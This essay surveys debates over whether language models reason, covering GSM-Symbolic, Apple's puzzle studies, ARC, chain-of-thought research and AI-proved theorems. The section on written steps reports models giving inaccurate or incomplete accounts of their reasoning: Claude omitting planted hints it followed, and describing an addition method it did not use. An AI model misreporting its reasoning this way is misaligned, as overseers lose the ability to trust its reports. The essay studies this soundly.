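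Placing the intelligence in human discourse raises a further difficulty. The ten people in the experiment had also learned the Monty Hall solution from others, the experimenters. If learning from others means that the intelligence belongs elsewhere, very little would belong to any individual. Collins might accept this, because he thinks of knowledge as collective, but then the argument would not distinguish people from models. His better argument is about what people can learn from one another that never gets written down.

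### Rules from animal research

People who study animals have long had to judge minds unlike their own. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, propose that AI researchers adopt methods from animal research, which guard against crediting a subject with too little ability as well as too much. For example, early tests suggested that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects. The experimenter hid a treat in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the treat there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the treat, but later work found that the container distracted them, and other tests suggest that they can track hidden objects.

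Language models have had similar trouble with arithmetic. They process text in chunks called tokens, and while a common number such as 100 may be a single token, a long number can be split awkwardly into several. Models do much better at sums when researchers reduce this problem. Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the opposite error by comparing Clever Hans with networks that recognise objects in photographs but fail when the images are changed in ways too small for people to see.

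Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, also warns against "anthropofabulation", or judging animals and machines against an exaggerated picture of human thought. Psychologists have compared children sitting on a familiar adult's lap with chimpanzees facing strangers through a plastic screen, overlooking that people depend on such help. Critics say neural networks need far too many examples, whereas a child can learn from one. Buckner answers that an infant who plays with a toy for ten minutes sees thousands of different views of it, and may replay them during sleep.

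This correction is fair, but it can only close part of the gap. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, played over 100 million games against itself, while Lee could not have played more than 50,000. To make up the difference, each of Lee's games would have to count as at least 2,000 of AlphaGo's. Buckner leaves language aside, but language models also see far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

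Buckner is also suspicious of words such as "real" and "genuine". Some critics say that real learning requires being able to prove what one has learned from formal definitions, which would mean that children never really learn to walk. A critic who relies on such words can always add a requirement when a machine passes the last test. Bender and Koller could do this less easily, because they had predicted that the bear problem would defeat a system like the octopus.

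Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily say a model may succeed without competence, as a cheating student does, but seldom consider that it may fail despite having competence, like a student with exam nerves.

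They call this first bias "auxiliary oversight". One way to test a model's grammar is to ask it which is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". Another is to measure which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that models often do better on the second test. The first also requires them to judge sentences explicitly, which is a separate skill. Thorndike's boxes had the same fault if, as Morgan suspected, hunger and confinement kept the cats from showing what they could do.

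The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks competence if it succeeds by a different method from ours. They say that a network that learns a general way of adding numbers can add, even if no person uses that method, whereas a network that has memorised a huge table of sums cannot, because its method doesn't work for new cases. This is still a process definition, but the process need not be human, so it would rule out dismissing Deep Blue merely because it did not think like Kasparov.

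The rule about auxiliary factors is harder to apply when people disagree about what an ability includes. Models did well at completing patterns of letters, such as applying a change made to ABC to other letters. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then found that models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues, who had reported the original success, replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. Researchers can supply such a tool, but even if the scores recover, someone may still say that counting is part of seeing the analogy.

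### Where the animal analogy fails

Unlike Köhler's chimpanzees, which could not read about the problems they were given, a language model may have trained on a test's questions, its answers and many explanations of why those answers are right. This undermines assumptions behind exams designed for humans. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* points out that people have given models IQ tests and medical licensing exams, even though a model may pass through memorization or shortcuts that examiners never had to consider in human candidates.

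A humanlike explanation is weaker evidence of humanlike reasoning when it comes from a language model than it would be from an ape. When a chimpanzee and a child solve a problem in the same way, their common ancestry gives some reason to think that similar processes are at work. Developers train language models to imitate human text, so a model's writing should resemble a person's whatever process produces it. That process could still be similar to a person's, since the best way to predict the end of a worked sum may be to do the sum.

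Millière and Rathkopf consider whether training on human data makes human thought the only proper standard for models. They answer that human abilities are a good place to start but should not be a requirement. This is a reasonable reply about standards, but it does not remove the problem of evidence, because even someone who accepts a thoroughly inhuman kind of reasoning needs to know whether the model worked out an answer or had seen it before.

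Morgan's canon is also hard to apply to language models. When a cat opens a latch, trial-and-error learning is fairly clearly a lower faculty than reasoning. When a model answers a question, the candidate for the lower faculty is retrieval from its training text. But Rothschild observes that if a model answers a new question by repeating an old passage, choosing the right passage is a very hard inference problem. No one has a scale that clearly ranks searching trillions of words for something relevant below working out the answer.

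In other ways, models are easier to study than animals. A researcher who has a copy of a model can give it the same problem a thousand times without tiring it or teaching it anything, and can examine every connection inside it. But researchers usually cannot control what a model was trained on. Birch could find young chimpanzees with little experience of sticks, whereas outsiders seldom know what is in a commercial model's training data. Højer plans to train small models on artificial text whose logical structure he controls, so that he knows exactly what they learned from. His results may not hold for a model trained on much of the internet.

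## Experiments on reasoning in language models, 2022–2026

Researchers who cannot see a model's training data can test for memorisation by changing the names and numbers in a problem. A model that has learned the method should do about as well as before, while one that has memorised the original question should do worse.

GSM8K is a benchmark of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only the four operations of arithmetic. The questions are public, so models may have trained on them. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple, which develops its own language models, turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question exam, then tested 25 models on them.

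Scores varied between versions by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the new versions, perhaps because the models had seen the originals in training. But the drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested. Changing the names in a question lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Adding conditions, such as a second price cut in a question about the cost of a phone call, also lowered scores.

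The largest drops in accuracy came from adding a remark that made no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks cut the accuracy of the worst-affected model by more than 65 per cent, and even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also became markedly less accurate.

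A pupil might make the same mistake, because every number in a school problem usually matters. Mirzadeh and colleagues partly addressed this objection by showing models eight worked examples in which the problem was solved correctly without using an irrelevant remark. Llama3-8B did no better with these examples, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current models are incapable of "genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to copy steps from their training data. They defined reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, requiring novelty to rule out memorised solutions. They wrote that a schoolchild with genuine mathematical understanding would not vary as much as the models did when only the names in a problem changed, but they did not test any schoolchildren. If reasoning is judged by outcomes instead, the relevant result from the same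 experiment is that GPT-4o solved new school problems about as reliably as old ones.

### The statistical re-evaluation

Fifty variants of one question are not fifty independent pieces of evidence, because a model that finds the phone-call problem hard will tend to get most of its variants wrong. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, therefore used a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty:

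$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 v + u_q$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a right answer, $v$ is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, and $u_q$ adjusts for the difficulty of question $q$. If $\beta_1$ is clearly below zero, the variants are harder for that model.

They retested 20 of the models, all small enough to download and run. When each model was analysed separately, eight scored significantly lower on the variants than on the originals. But 20 such tests can be expected to produce about one false positive, and after a correction for this only one drop remained statistically significant. Microsoft's phi-2 had fallen from 60 per cent on the originals to 39.7 per cent on the variants.

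Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although the Apple group had said the range did not increase significantly. After accounting for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. When phi-2 wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to the computer, its drop disappeared. It had apparently chosen the right steps but made arithmetic errors, which still counts as reasoning under the process definition.

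The other drops may still be real, because a test with only 100 original questions can easily miss a drop of a few points. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, which would be surprising if the changes made no difference. However, all 20 answered the same questions, so a few originals with easy numbers could have produced the pattern. The re-evaluation also left out OpenAI's models and the questions with irrelevant remarks added, so it does not affect the study's most striking result.

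Results also depend on how deeply a researcher changes a problem. *GSM-Symbolic* mostly kept the steps of a solution the same. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used more advanced mathematics and found that rewriting the core of a problem reduced models' accuracy far more than renaming its parts did.

### What a drop from 95 to 88 would mean

Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 original problems right, and 88 of 100 variants, one for each original.

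Someone who holds the outcome definition will treat 88 per cent as the better estimate of the model's performance on unfamiliar problems, and will say that the model reasons if 88 per cent counts as reliable. By that estimate, the original test overstated the model's performance by seven points.

Applying the process definition means explaining the 88 right answers as well as the seven lost ones. A model that had only memorised the originals would fail nearly all the variants, so this one must have learned something more general. Its mistakes may show what it learned. If it set up the problems correctly but multiplied wrongly, its method carried over to the variants. If it gave the original answer to a variant, it was recalling answers at least some of the time.

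Neither score is conclusive for someone who holds the understanding definition. They would want to know whether the model can tell which changes matter, such as a change from buying packs of pencils to filling them.

A significance test asks how often chance alone would produce such a gap if the variants were no harder than the originals. The answer depends on something the two scores do not show. If the model lost seven problems and gained none, the probability of a result that lopsided is

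$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7 \approx 0.016$$

which most researchers would call significant. But the model might have lost ten problems and gained three that it had previously got wrong. The scores would still be 95 and 88, but the probability would be about 0.09, which most would not call significant.

A human comparison group would show whether the variants are harder for everyone. If pupils' scores fall from 90 to 83 on the same problems, the model's drop is not peculiar to machines, and anyone who takes it as proof that the model cannot reason must conclude the same about the pupils. If the pupils' scores stay at 90, the model probably depends on some feature of the original problems that the pupils do not need.

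### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 another Apple group, with some of the same members, turned from school problems to puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) noted that models did worse on the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better. The models might have trained on the older questions. Puzzles partly avoid this problem because researchers can make them any size and check every move with a program.

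The best known of their four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

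The group tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and compared some of them with versions that did not produce a long chain of thought. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium size. Beyond a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi, both kinds failed almost every time. In River Crossing the models mostly failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

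Two other results were more surprising. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models' chains of thought got shorter, although they were well below the output limit. When the prompt included a procedure for solving the puzzle, the models still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

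### Objections to the puzzle results

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The clearest objection was that Apple had marked models wrong on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, because they involve six or more pairs and a boat that holds only three people. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases from a revised version of their paper, but pointed out that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where a solution exists.

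Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write their answers, but Lawsen's own estimate of about ten tokens per move contradicts this. At that rate, the solution for eight disks needs about 2,550 tokens, and Apple allowed 64,000. Lawsen then suggested that models choose to stop early, and cited one that wrote it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. This may explain some incomplete answers, but it does not explain wrong moves. With ten disks, the models typically made their first wrong move after about 100 of the 1,023 required moves.

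A better objection is that small errors add up. The Decoder describes a version of it from a team at the drug company Pfizer, who calculated that a model that gets 99.99 per cent of its steps right would still fail more than half the time on a long enough puzzle. At that rate it would solve eight disks about 97 per cent of the time, so the Pfizer figure cannot explain Apple's results. A slightly lower one can. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks in 18.2 per cent of its attempts, which is about what a model would achieve if it got 99.33 per cent of its moves right:

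$$0.9933^{255} \approx 0.18$$

The same model would solve the seven-disk puzzle 43 per cent of the time and the nine-disk puzzle 3 per cent of the time, and would on average make its first mistake at about move 150. The apparent sudden collapse may therefore come from a small, steady error rate. But a steady error rate does not explain why Claude sometimes failed earlier with twelve disks than with ten, or why the chains of thought got shorter.

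The disagreement over programs depends more on definitions. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always wrote a correct one. Under the outcome definition, a model that does this has solved the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues answered that they wanted to test the model's own steps. They compared writing a program to asking to use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand, and also appealed to Searle's Chinese room. They have a point about this puzzle, because it is a standard programming exercise and a model could easily have learned the program from its training data.

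Their own experiment with supplied procedures has a similar weakness. The procedure for the Tower of Hanoi gives the exact moves, but the one for the checkers puzzle tells the model to try possible moves and go back when they fail, which leaves most of the search to the model. Failure on the checkers puzzle therefore can't be attributed only to not following instructions. *LEAD* (2026) describes a more informative version of the test, which supplies the best strategy for both puzzles and distinguishes between choosing a wrong move and recording its result wrongly.

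Shojaee and colleagues did not compare the models with people. Marcus welcomed the study, but conceded in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He answered that people invented computers to do such tedious work, and noted that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with a program in 1957. This is a reasonable complaint about an expensive product, but it does not show that a model is not reasoning when it fails where people also fail.

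### Results from newer models

Later in 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer could not explain a failure. The model still began to fail at about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving disks back and forth endlessly.

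In River Crossing, however, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because one pair can row every other pair across in turn, so the long solution repeats a single procedure. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such procedure works. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. This counts against both Apple's way of comparing puzzles and the claim that their replication vindicated the models.

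Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong. He blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He gave no results from the puzzles, but said it would be interesting to revisit them.

Models still struggled with other long problems in 2026. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models on circuits that take many steps to solve. On the deepest circuits, they were right about 1 per cent of the time without tools and 88 per cent of the time when they could write and run code. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs. The best models could chain non-trivial steps together, but accuracy was close to zero when the gap was long and there were many rules to choose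 from. These tests used different problems from Apple's, so they do not refute Bubeck, but they show that some leading models still had a limit of the kind Apple described, and that it mostly disappeared when a computer did the exact steps.

Whether that counts as the model's own success depends on what people are judging. A company that wants a correct answer can judge the model and its tools together. Someone who uses a process definition may want to know which part did the reasoning, although nobody denies that people reason when they use pencil and paper for long sums. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory obtained results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whatever they call it.

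### Chollet's ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had proposed a different criterion in 2019. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce as much skill as they like by adding training data or built-in knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers had done for chess. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks were. If two players reach the same standard, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

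His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each shows a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Every puzzle has a new rule, and Chollet tried to make the puzzles depend only on knowledge that young children have, such as what an object is and how to count.

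In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles, and in 2024 GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent. In December 2024 a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent within the organisers' limit on computing, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing. The higher score is the better result under the outcome definition, but not clearly under Chollet's, because the extra points took so much more computing.

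Chollet and his colleagues released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, while the reasoning models of the time scored below 10 per cent. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6 per cent. ARC-AGI-3, released the following month, uses small video games without instructions, so players have to discover the controls and the goal. Its score depends partly on how many actions a system takes compared with people. At its release, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored below 1 per cent.

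Chollet has kept the criterion he published in 2019, although changing the test each time machines catch up looks like the AI effect. Counting actions brings the test closer to that criterion. Evidence against the first version also appeared before language models did well on it. In 2020, a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations won a contest by solving about a fifth of the hidden puzzles, which suggested that some of the puzzles needed more searching than learning.

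The series has a different weakness. If the designers look for tasks that people find easy and current models find hard, each new version will have a gap between people and models at release. That gap shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are in ordinary work.

Melanie Mitchell and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute tested whether models solve this kind of puzzle in the intended way. They used a simpler set of puzzles built around basic concepts and asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. When the grids were given as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their rules captured the intended idea less often than people's did and relied more on "surface-level 'shortcuts'", as quoted in Quanta Magazine. For example, the intended rule might be to keep the top shape, in a puzzle where the top shape is also the largest in every example. A solver that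 keeps the largest shape would pass until it was tested on a grid where the top shape was not the largest.

When given the grids as pictures, the models made many more mistakes, but they often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore understated their competence with pictures and overstated it in the other format. Both conclusions depend on the models having used the rules they wrote, which other researchers have had reason to doubt.

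### Do the written steps matter?

In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman at New York University trained small models to solve artificial problems with strings of dots in place of a chain of thought. The dots worked about as well as meaningful steps on these problems. They give a model more computation before it has to answer. The result shows that a chain of thought can help without being meaningful. It doesn't show that most chains of thought are meaningless, because the models needed special training to use the dots. Merrill told Quanta Magazine that there is "no guarantee" that the text has to mean anything.

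Kambhampati's group trained models to find paths through mazes, some on correct records of a search and others on records from different mazes. Training on the mismatched records did not make models worse at finding paths. Even a model trained only on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid record and then gave a correct path, so a reader could not conclude from an invalid record that the path was wrong.

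In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, studied large open reasoning models on mathematics questions. They found that between 30 and 60 per cent of the written steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answer, and that they could remove half the steps with little loss.

Some of the steps that did not affect the answer may be repetition. In one chain of thought printed by Shojaee and colleagues, the model solves the Tower of Hanoi with two disks, which takes three moves, and then repeats the solution six times. Removing one of those repetitions would not change the answer, just as crossing out a pupil's second check would not. Between 40 and 70 per cent of steps did affect the answer. The finding is a good reason not to treat a chain of thought as a complete record, but it does not show that the text plays no part in producing the answer.

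A chain of thought can also leave out something that influenced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, its chain of thought mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that the usual training encourages models to write faithful accounts, since it mainly rewards good answers.

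*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if editing a step in the text changes the answer, this is evidence only that the text helped produce the answer. Such experiments do not reveal what the network did internally, and the model might have taken the right steps without writing them down.

### Steps inside the network

Some evidence suggests that models work through intermediate steps to reach an answer. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity representing Texas between the activity for Dallas and the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas activity with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not explain this change, although they also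 found signs of such a link working alongside the two-step route.

The same group studied how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the approximate total, another computed the last digit, 5, and the two combined to give 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described carrying the one, as schoolbooks do. That explanation was false, but the method the model had used also works for other numbers.

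These results are the best evidence so far that language models reason under the process definition, because the researchers intervened in a step and saw the answer change as predicted. They also show why the chain of thought is the wrong place to look for proof. But naming a capital and adding two numbers are very short tasks, so the results do not show that a model solves a long problem by a long series of such steps. Lindsey and colleagues also said that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

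### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati thinks models mostly retrieve what they absorbed in training, which he calls "approximate retrieval", and he uses this view to explain most of these findings. He thinks the intermediate text makes a model more likely to retrieve something like the right solution. He told Quanta Magazine that this is like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where it hardly matters which words you mumble. His view would explain why dots or wrong steps can help, and why models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where a checker can pick out the correct solutions for training. He thinks Apple's puzzles exposed an "inference horizon", the number of steps for which training has prepared a model, and that newer models have a longer horizon but still haven't learned the algorithm.

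Shojaee and colleagues at Apple compared how models performed on different puzzles, and their results fit this account. The models could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, which is common online, but went wrong after about four in River Crossing, which is rarer. The researchers suggested the same explanation, though they did not know what the models had trained on.

The Dallas experiment fits Kambhampati's retrieval account less well, because the model seems to have combined two facts rather than found one answer. Kambhampati could reply that the model retrieved each fact and then joined them, as he does describe models "stitching together" a plausible result. But people also solve problems by combining what they remember. The more combining his account allows, the less it differs from reasoning, so he would need to say what kind of new solution retrieval could not produce.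 His idea of a horizon is easier to test. A model that has learned an algorithm should keep following it well beyond the lengths it was trained on, apart from occasional slips.

Bubeck's complaint about obsolete models applies to more than Apple's paper. The models trained on dots and mazes were tiny, and the researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine agreed that failures in small open models may not carry over to the best commercial ones. Critics cannot easily repeat their experiments on the commercial models because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought. For its geometry proof of May 2026, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model, although Bubeck said that the company had released the chain of thought itself and that anyone could look at it. Outsiders cannot use a summary to test whether deleting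 a step from the model's reasoning would change the proof.

### Mossel on refutability

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* (2026) that this secrecy makes claims about machine reasoning unscientific by Popper's standard of falsifiability. Outsiders cannot search a model's training data for an earlier version of its discovery. They often cannot repeat the experiment, because companies keep updating their models. Without the full conversation, they cannot tell how much the human user contributed. Like Marcus, Mossel also wants to know about the failed attempts.

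In a later version of *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) asked researchers who credit a discovery to an AI system to publish the model, its training code, the training data in searchable form, and the complete record of prompts and replies. None of the major commercial models meets this standard, though IBM has released the data, training procedure and model for its Granite family. Mossel also suggested a test that needs less disclosure, in which researchers compare how well a model answers questions about older results and newly established ones.

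These are sensible requests, but Mossel overstates the problem. A claim can be refutable even when nobody can fully confirm it. If a company says that its model found a new proof, anyone who finds the same proof in an old journal can refute the claim without seeing the training data. A model can also fail experiments that use freshly generated puzzles or altered problems. Secrecy most weakens claims about how a model reached its answer, and it weakens the claim that the model only retrieved the answer as much as the claim that it reasoned.

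### Titles, benchmark names and headlines

Neither side has described these results carefully. The title of *The Illusion of Thinking* states a conclusion, but the paper only raises questions about how models reason and calls its puzzles "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". According to Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered its warnings, and critics took it as conclusive evidence that the models were stochastic parrots. Marcus raised the idea of a knockout blow in the title of his article, but warned readers in the text of a weakness in the argument.

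The summary of the replication says that models "effortlessly" solve River Crossing with more than 100 pairs. The experiments stopped at 100, and the summary does not mention that those puzzles were easy because the boat had four seats. Lawsen's title presents Apple's result as an illusion too, although the best evidence in the reply came from a few trials in which models had to give a different kind of answer.

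Benchmark names have the fault that McDermott found in program names. "Symbolic" in *GSM-Symbolic* refers to the templates that generate the questions, and a high score would not show that a model reasons with symbols. Chollet's puzzles had "reasoning" in their name from the start, and later versions added "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), although Chollet says that solving them would not mean a system has AGI. The Santa Fe results show that a model can complete such puzzles without finding the abstraction that the name implies.

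Researchers also overstate other researchers' results when they cite them. Mossel, who calls for more rigour, writes that just changing the proper nouns or numbers in school problems makes models' performance "collapse". But Mirzadeh and colleagues had found that changing names affected performance relatively little, and that GPT-4o scored almost as well on the new problems as on the old ones.

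## Mathematicians separate solving from understanding, 1976–2026

Many mathematicians now accept that AI systems can prove important theorems, but complain that a correct proof may teach people very little. Mathematicians had a similar argument in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour.

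Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this map must contain at least one. They then used a computer to show that if a map containing any of these arrangements needs five colours, so does some smaller map. That contradicts the choice of the smallest map, so no map needs five colours. The calculation took more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

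In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it works. He imagined Martians who admire a genius named Simon so much that, when his arguments grow too long to follow, they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko granted that people had better evidence for trusting a computer than the Martians had for trusting Simon, but he thought it was the kind of evidence experiments give. Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that surveying is how people check a proof and not part of what makes it a proof, so an argument too long for them to survey could still be one.

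Proofs that people can survey can also be wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem that any mathematician could read, but nobody exposed its mistake for eleven years. According to a well-known story, when Haken's son Armin lectured on the 1976 proof, listeners over forty distrusted the computer, while those under forty distrusted the 700 pages of hand calculation. In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft used a proof-checking program to confirm the whole argument, which removed most of the remaining doubt but did not help anyone understand why four colours are enough.

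### Thurston on human understanding

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that few people had doubted Appel and Haken's theorem. He thought the real trouble was that they also wanted to understand it. Collas (2026) recalls in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding, rather than how they prove theorems.

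His best evidence came from his own career. As a young man he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and within a few years other people were leaving the subject. His papers were hard to learn from, and mathematicians were warning one another that he was solving all its open problems. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent more time explaining how he thought, and many others went on to prove theorems of their own.

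Thurston had a reputation to defend, because in 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had complained that he announced a great theorem about three-dimensional spaces without publishing a full proof. They were worried about speculative mathematics inspired by physics, and wanted to reserve a major share of the credit for whoever supplied the rigorous argument. Mathematicians could therefore stress proof when their rivals were physicists and understanding when the rival was a machine, much as Tyndall described science differently to clergymen and engineers. But Thurston was answering Jaffe and Quinn, not trying to exclude language models, which did not yet exist, and he applied his standard to his own early work.

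Like De Toffoli and Duede, Thurston was concerned with what a proof's readers understand. A machine that fully understood why a theorem was true but could not explain it to anyone would count as reasoning under the understanding definition, but by Thurston's standard it would have contributed little to mathematics.

### What AI proved in 2026

The geometry problem that OpenAI's model solved in May 2026 was Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946. Let $u(n)$ be the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among $n$ points in a plane. Erdős conjectured that $u(n)$ grows only slightly faster than $n$, so that for every $\varepsilon > 0$

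$$u(n) \le n^{1+\varepsilon}$$

once $n$ is large enough. The model proved this false. For some fixed $\varepsilon$, there are arbitrarily large sets of points that break the limit. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

The other results concern the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of a fluid:

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

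Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $f$ any outside force. A famous problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, is whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it need not, because speeds can become infinite even under a smooth force. In *Transformation*, a column in Quanta Magazine, Kakaes reports that 10,000 autonomous AI agents found the proof under the direction of the company's mathematicians. A computer checked it.

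On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, produced with a great deal of help from AI, that the same thing can happen with no outside force ($f = 0$). Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, described the result on his blog and reported that this proof also has a version that a computer can check. Live Science had reported in September that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the method for its own proof after hearing about the pair's unpublished work, and that OpenAI denied having seen that work. A proof checker tests whether each step follows, so it cannot settle a dispute about where an idea came from.

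Another problem was solved that summer before mathematicians understood the solution. On 23 August Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", which is roughly a way to label its points with triples of complex numbers that fit together smoothly from one patch to the next. Mathematicians had wondered about this since 1947. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped write the paper of nearly 100 pages, which the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Boris Alexeev of OpenAI then produced a formal proof of a version of the statement. Abouzaid told Kakaes that this made people confident of the result, but that the effort to digest Alpöge's argument had only just begun. Experts had previously been confident that no such structure could exist, as an influential 1996 paper had asserted.

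### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists issued a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It had more than 7,200 signatories within five days, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the medallists acknowledged a sharp recent rise in language models' mathematical ability and accepted that models had solved important open problems in several fields. They also allowed that AI may have correct and original ideas, but said that such ideas will not come alive unless human mathematicians develop them. All of this is compatible with the view that the models reason exactly as people do.

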